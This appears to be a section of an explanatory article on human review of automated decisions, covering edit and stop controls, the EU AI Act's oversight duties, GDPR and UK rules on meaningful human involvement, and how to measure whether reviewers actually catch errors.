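One reason to keep an edit control is *contestability*, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. A readable concept gives them something specific to dispute. An applicant who learns that a model scored "missed payments" as present can send bank statements, and staff can then correct the entry and recompute the decision.

A formal route of appeal may not be enough to build trust. In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that being able to appeal content moderation decisions did not make users see the platform as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, although users had asked for human review. When users imagined a process they could influence, they needed the platform's help with access, representation and making their case. An edit control that only staff can use does not give applicants this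 help.

Overseers may also have important information that the model lacks, and Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can improve forecasts in such cases. A teacher might know, for example, that a student was ill on the day of the test. The tight limits that protected accuracy in the Dietvorst experiments would prevent a useful correction here. A designer could allow large edits only when the person records the new information, so that someone else can check it later.

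Rare but severe errors are the strongest reason to keep the control. Suppose that 10,000 decisions include 5 errors that each do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. If reviewers stop 2 of these but turn 100 correct decisions into ordinary mistakes, the number of errors rises by 98, but total harm falls by the equivalent of 1,900 ordinary mistakes (2,000 − 100). With 100 spoiled decisions, and ignoring the cost of reviewers' time, review would reduce harm if it stopped more than 2% of the severe errors. But people are especially likely to miss rare errors, so testing is needed to show whether reviewers can reach even that rate. A stop button may also suit these cases better than an edit, because the reviewer only has to recognise that something is badly wrong, not work out which value to correct.

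### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current text of the relevant article, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

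- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

Article 14 does not require a system to have editable concepts, reasoning or plans. These could help an overseer interpret the output, but an edit control alone would probably not satisfy the requirement that the overseer be able to override that output. The decision sometimes stays wrong after a correct edit, so the overseer also needs a way to change it directly.

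The requirement on automation bias is weak because it concerns reviewers' awareness of the bias, not their behaviour. Urging Mackworth's participants to be attentive had no effect, and a warning on a reviewer's screen may not work either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that awareness is also hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can display a warning, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets. Article 26 requires these organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

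In remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently caught 39% of false matches, together they would catch about 63% (1 − 0.61²). The real figure would probably be lower, because an image that misleads one person may well mislead the other.

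None of these duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which could specify what counts as effective oversight.

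### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to exaggerate that person's role.

The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, addressed token human review in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely rubber-stamps a computer's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines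 on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that a review should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person provides. A reviewer who sees only the model's list of concepts, without the photograph or file behind it, could hardly do that.

The UK now has a similar test in statute. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and makes the extent of profiling relevant. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, for other organisations, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*,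 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator expects employers to ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A correction after the rejection letter has gone out would therefore not count. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

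The ICO's *What is ADM* describes an insurance premium based on a risk score as an automated decision if no person is meaningfully involved. If the insurer let a clerk edit the factors behind each score, but the clerk accepted every score unread, the premium would still be an automated decision in substance, because the clerk would have no actual influence on it.

The test also applies to each decision separately. In the system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, reviewers see 5,000. The other 95,000 are solely automated, however good the edit control is, and anyone significantly affected by one of them is entitled to the legal safeguards. In the UK, these include information about the decision, the right to contest it and the right to have a person intervene.

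### Evidence that the oversight works

Neither Article 14 nor the Working Party's guidelines set a minimum share of errors that overseers must correct. An organisation could therefore offer a training certificate and a screenshot of the override button as evidence of oversight without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, suggests better evidence for some of the duties, such as testing explanations on the people who will use them and logging every override. The table combines its suggestions with measures from the experiments on editing and error detection.

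| Duty | Evidence on paper | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | A manual and a training record | Overseers can predict which kinds of case it gets wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Overseers catch planted errors, including confident ones |
| Interpret the output | An explanation beside each decision | The actual overseers judge cases better with it than without it |
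| Override or reverse decisions | A button and a written policy | Correction and disruption rates, and overrides that arrive in time |
| Stop the system | A stop button | Unannounced drills that measure how long a safe stop takes |

A *seeded-error test* is the most direct measure. The organisation plants known errors among ordinary cases, counts how many the reviewers catch and prevents the planted decisions from taking effect. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way. The planted errors should include subtle ones, since people catch conspicuous errors much more easily, and they should be rare enough that reviewers don't come to expect them. The test also needs enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to between 31% and 50%.

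Planted errors can test whether reviewers catch wrong decisions, but not how often they spoil right ones. To measure both, independent experts can judge a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing what the model or the reviewer decided. Checking the model's original decisions and the final ones against the experts' judgments then gives the correction rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers fixed, and the disruption rate, which is the share of right decisions they spoiled. The sample has to include cases that reviewers approved, because those include the errors they missed.

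Override logs are useful only alongside judgments of whether the overridden decisions were wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 300 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check them all and override 300. One overrides exactly the 300 wrong ones, while the other picks at random, correcting about 9 decisions and spoiling about 291. Both logs show an override rate of 3%. If reviewers override right and wrong decisions at the same rate, an organisation would struggle to call their involvement meaningful.

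The log for an edit control should record the model's original values, each edit, the recomputed decision and any direct override that followed. Many overrides straight after an edit would suggest that people are making corrections the model doesn't respond to. The log should also record when the decision took effect, so an auditor can identify edits that came too late.

A reviewer who approves a list of 112 concepts in 5 seconds can't have checked most of them. But a long review doesn't show that the check was good, because the reviewer may have spent the time on checks that would never expose the error.

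An employer could misuse these measurements by disciplining the reviewers with the lowest scores, which would create another moral crumple zone. If one reviewer misses far more planted errors than colleagues with the same cases and workload, that person may need training or a different job. If nearly everyone misses them, the employer has to change the workload, the interface or the system.
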